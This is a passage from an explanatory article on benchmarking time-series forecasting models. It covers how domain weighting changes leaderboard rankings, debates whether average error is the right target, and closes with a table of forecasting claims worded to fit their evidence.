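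Changing the weight given to each domain can reverse a close ranking, but a large lead like that of Chronos-2 over TFT is much harder to overturn. In the 2024 GIFT-Eval results, PatchTST has the best average rank over all 97 configurations, at 5.72, and the large Moirai is second at 5.99. Energy counts for eight times as much as sales in that average, and cloud data, where PatchTST is strongest, counts for five times as much as sales. Averaging the published ranks with equal weight for each of the seven domains puts Moirai first, with 5.85 to PatchTST's 5.90.

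However, equal weights do not make the datasets representative. They raise the combined weight of the Jena station's three tasks from 3% to almost 9%, and they cannot account for domains that fev-bench lacks. A stable average can also hide a failure in one domain. A model that wins 90% of its comparisons in six domains and 30% in the seventh averages 81%, which would still put it near the top and mislead users in the seventh domain.

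The rankings on TIME also changed noticeably when Qiao and colleagues gave equal weight to each variable instead of each task. They consider the right choice an open question. For a user with one kind of data, the most useful average includes only tasks that resemble their own.

### Is average error the right target?

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, argue that researchers have come to treat lower average error as the goal of forecasting. They ask what has improved when a new model reduces MSE by 0.003 on ETT. A forecast can have a lower error and still miss a change in trend, and users in energy or finance may care more about the trend than about every fluctuation. They propose judging forecasts on accuracy, whether they preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and how well they support decisions.

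They also recommend looking at individual test windows. Their plots of ETT forecasts show large differences between the same model's best, worst and most typical windows. A high error may come from a few outliers that no sensible model would have forecast.

Some evidence about ranges supports this criticism. Sundial was among the most accurate models 12 hours ahead on the Polish grid. But in the 24-hour tests by Michael and colleagues, its 80% ranges contained only about 35% of the actual values.

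The main reply is that a shared measure makes results comparable. If developers could choose their own measures, each could pick one that favours their model, much as they can with datasets. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto accept that standard tests have made comparison easier, and they want their diagnostics to supplement average scores rather than replace them. They also acknowledge that scoring trends, as they propose, is difficult because methods for separating a trend from the rest of a series rely on different assumptions. Researchers would first have to agree on what the trend was.

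Their finance example is also weak. They point out that traders profit from moving averages that do not minimise forecast error. But a moving average is a trading signal, not a forecast of a particular value, so its success is little evidence for how to score forecasts. They also do not test whether their wider criteria would change how any models rank.

A shared accuracy measure can reflect what forecast errors cost a particular user. Suppose a shop loses €9 for each missed sale and €1 for each unsold item. It should order the 0.9 quantile of demand. The quantile loss at that level penalises a shortage nine times as heavily as a surplus, so a lower loss means a lower cost. Most leaderboards average the loss over nine quantile levels, which doesn't match any shop's costs exactly. If they published the loss at each level separately, the shop could rank the models by its own costs while still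 using the same test as everyone else.

### Claims that fit their evidence

A well-worded claim specifies the models, the data, the period, the measure and any feature of the test that could have decided the result. The table gives examples.

| Too broad | Supported by the evidence |
|---|---|
| Pretrained models are best for energy. | On Poland's national grid in 2024–25, three zero-shot models had less than a third of ARIMA's error 12 hours ahead, in a test without a seasonal naive baseline. |
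| Small networks beat pretrained models on electricity use. | For one home, SAMFormer had a 5% lower error than fine-tuned TimesFM, but zero-shot TiRex appears to have had a lower error than both. |
| Pretrained models cannot forecast cloud data. | With less than two days of context, six pretrained models had higher errors than the seasonal naive forecast on 50 busy series from Huawei's cloud. |
| PatchTST is better at weather forecasting. | On readings from one station in Jena in late 2020, PatchTST had a 3% lower squared error than the best zero-shot model in TSFM-Bench. |
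| Pretrained and dataset-trained models are equally good for retail. | On four sales datasets without prices or promotions, TFT and the 2024 version of TimesFM had almost the same error. |
| Pretrained models are better than dataset-trained ones. | On 100 public tasks in fev-bench, Chronos-2 had about 22% lower quantile loss than TFT, the best dataset-trained model there, and the gap was similar when each domain had equal weight. |
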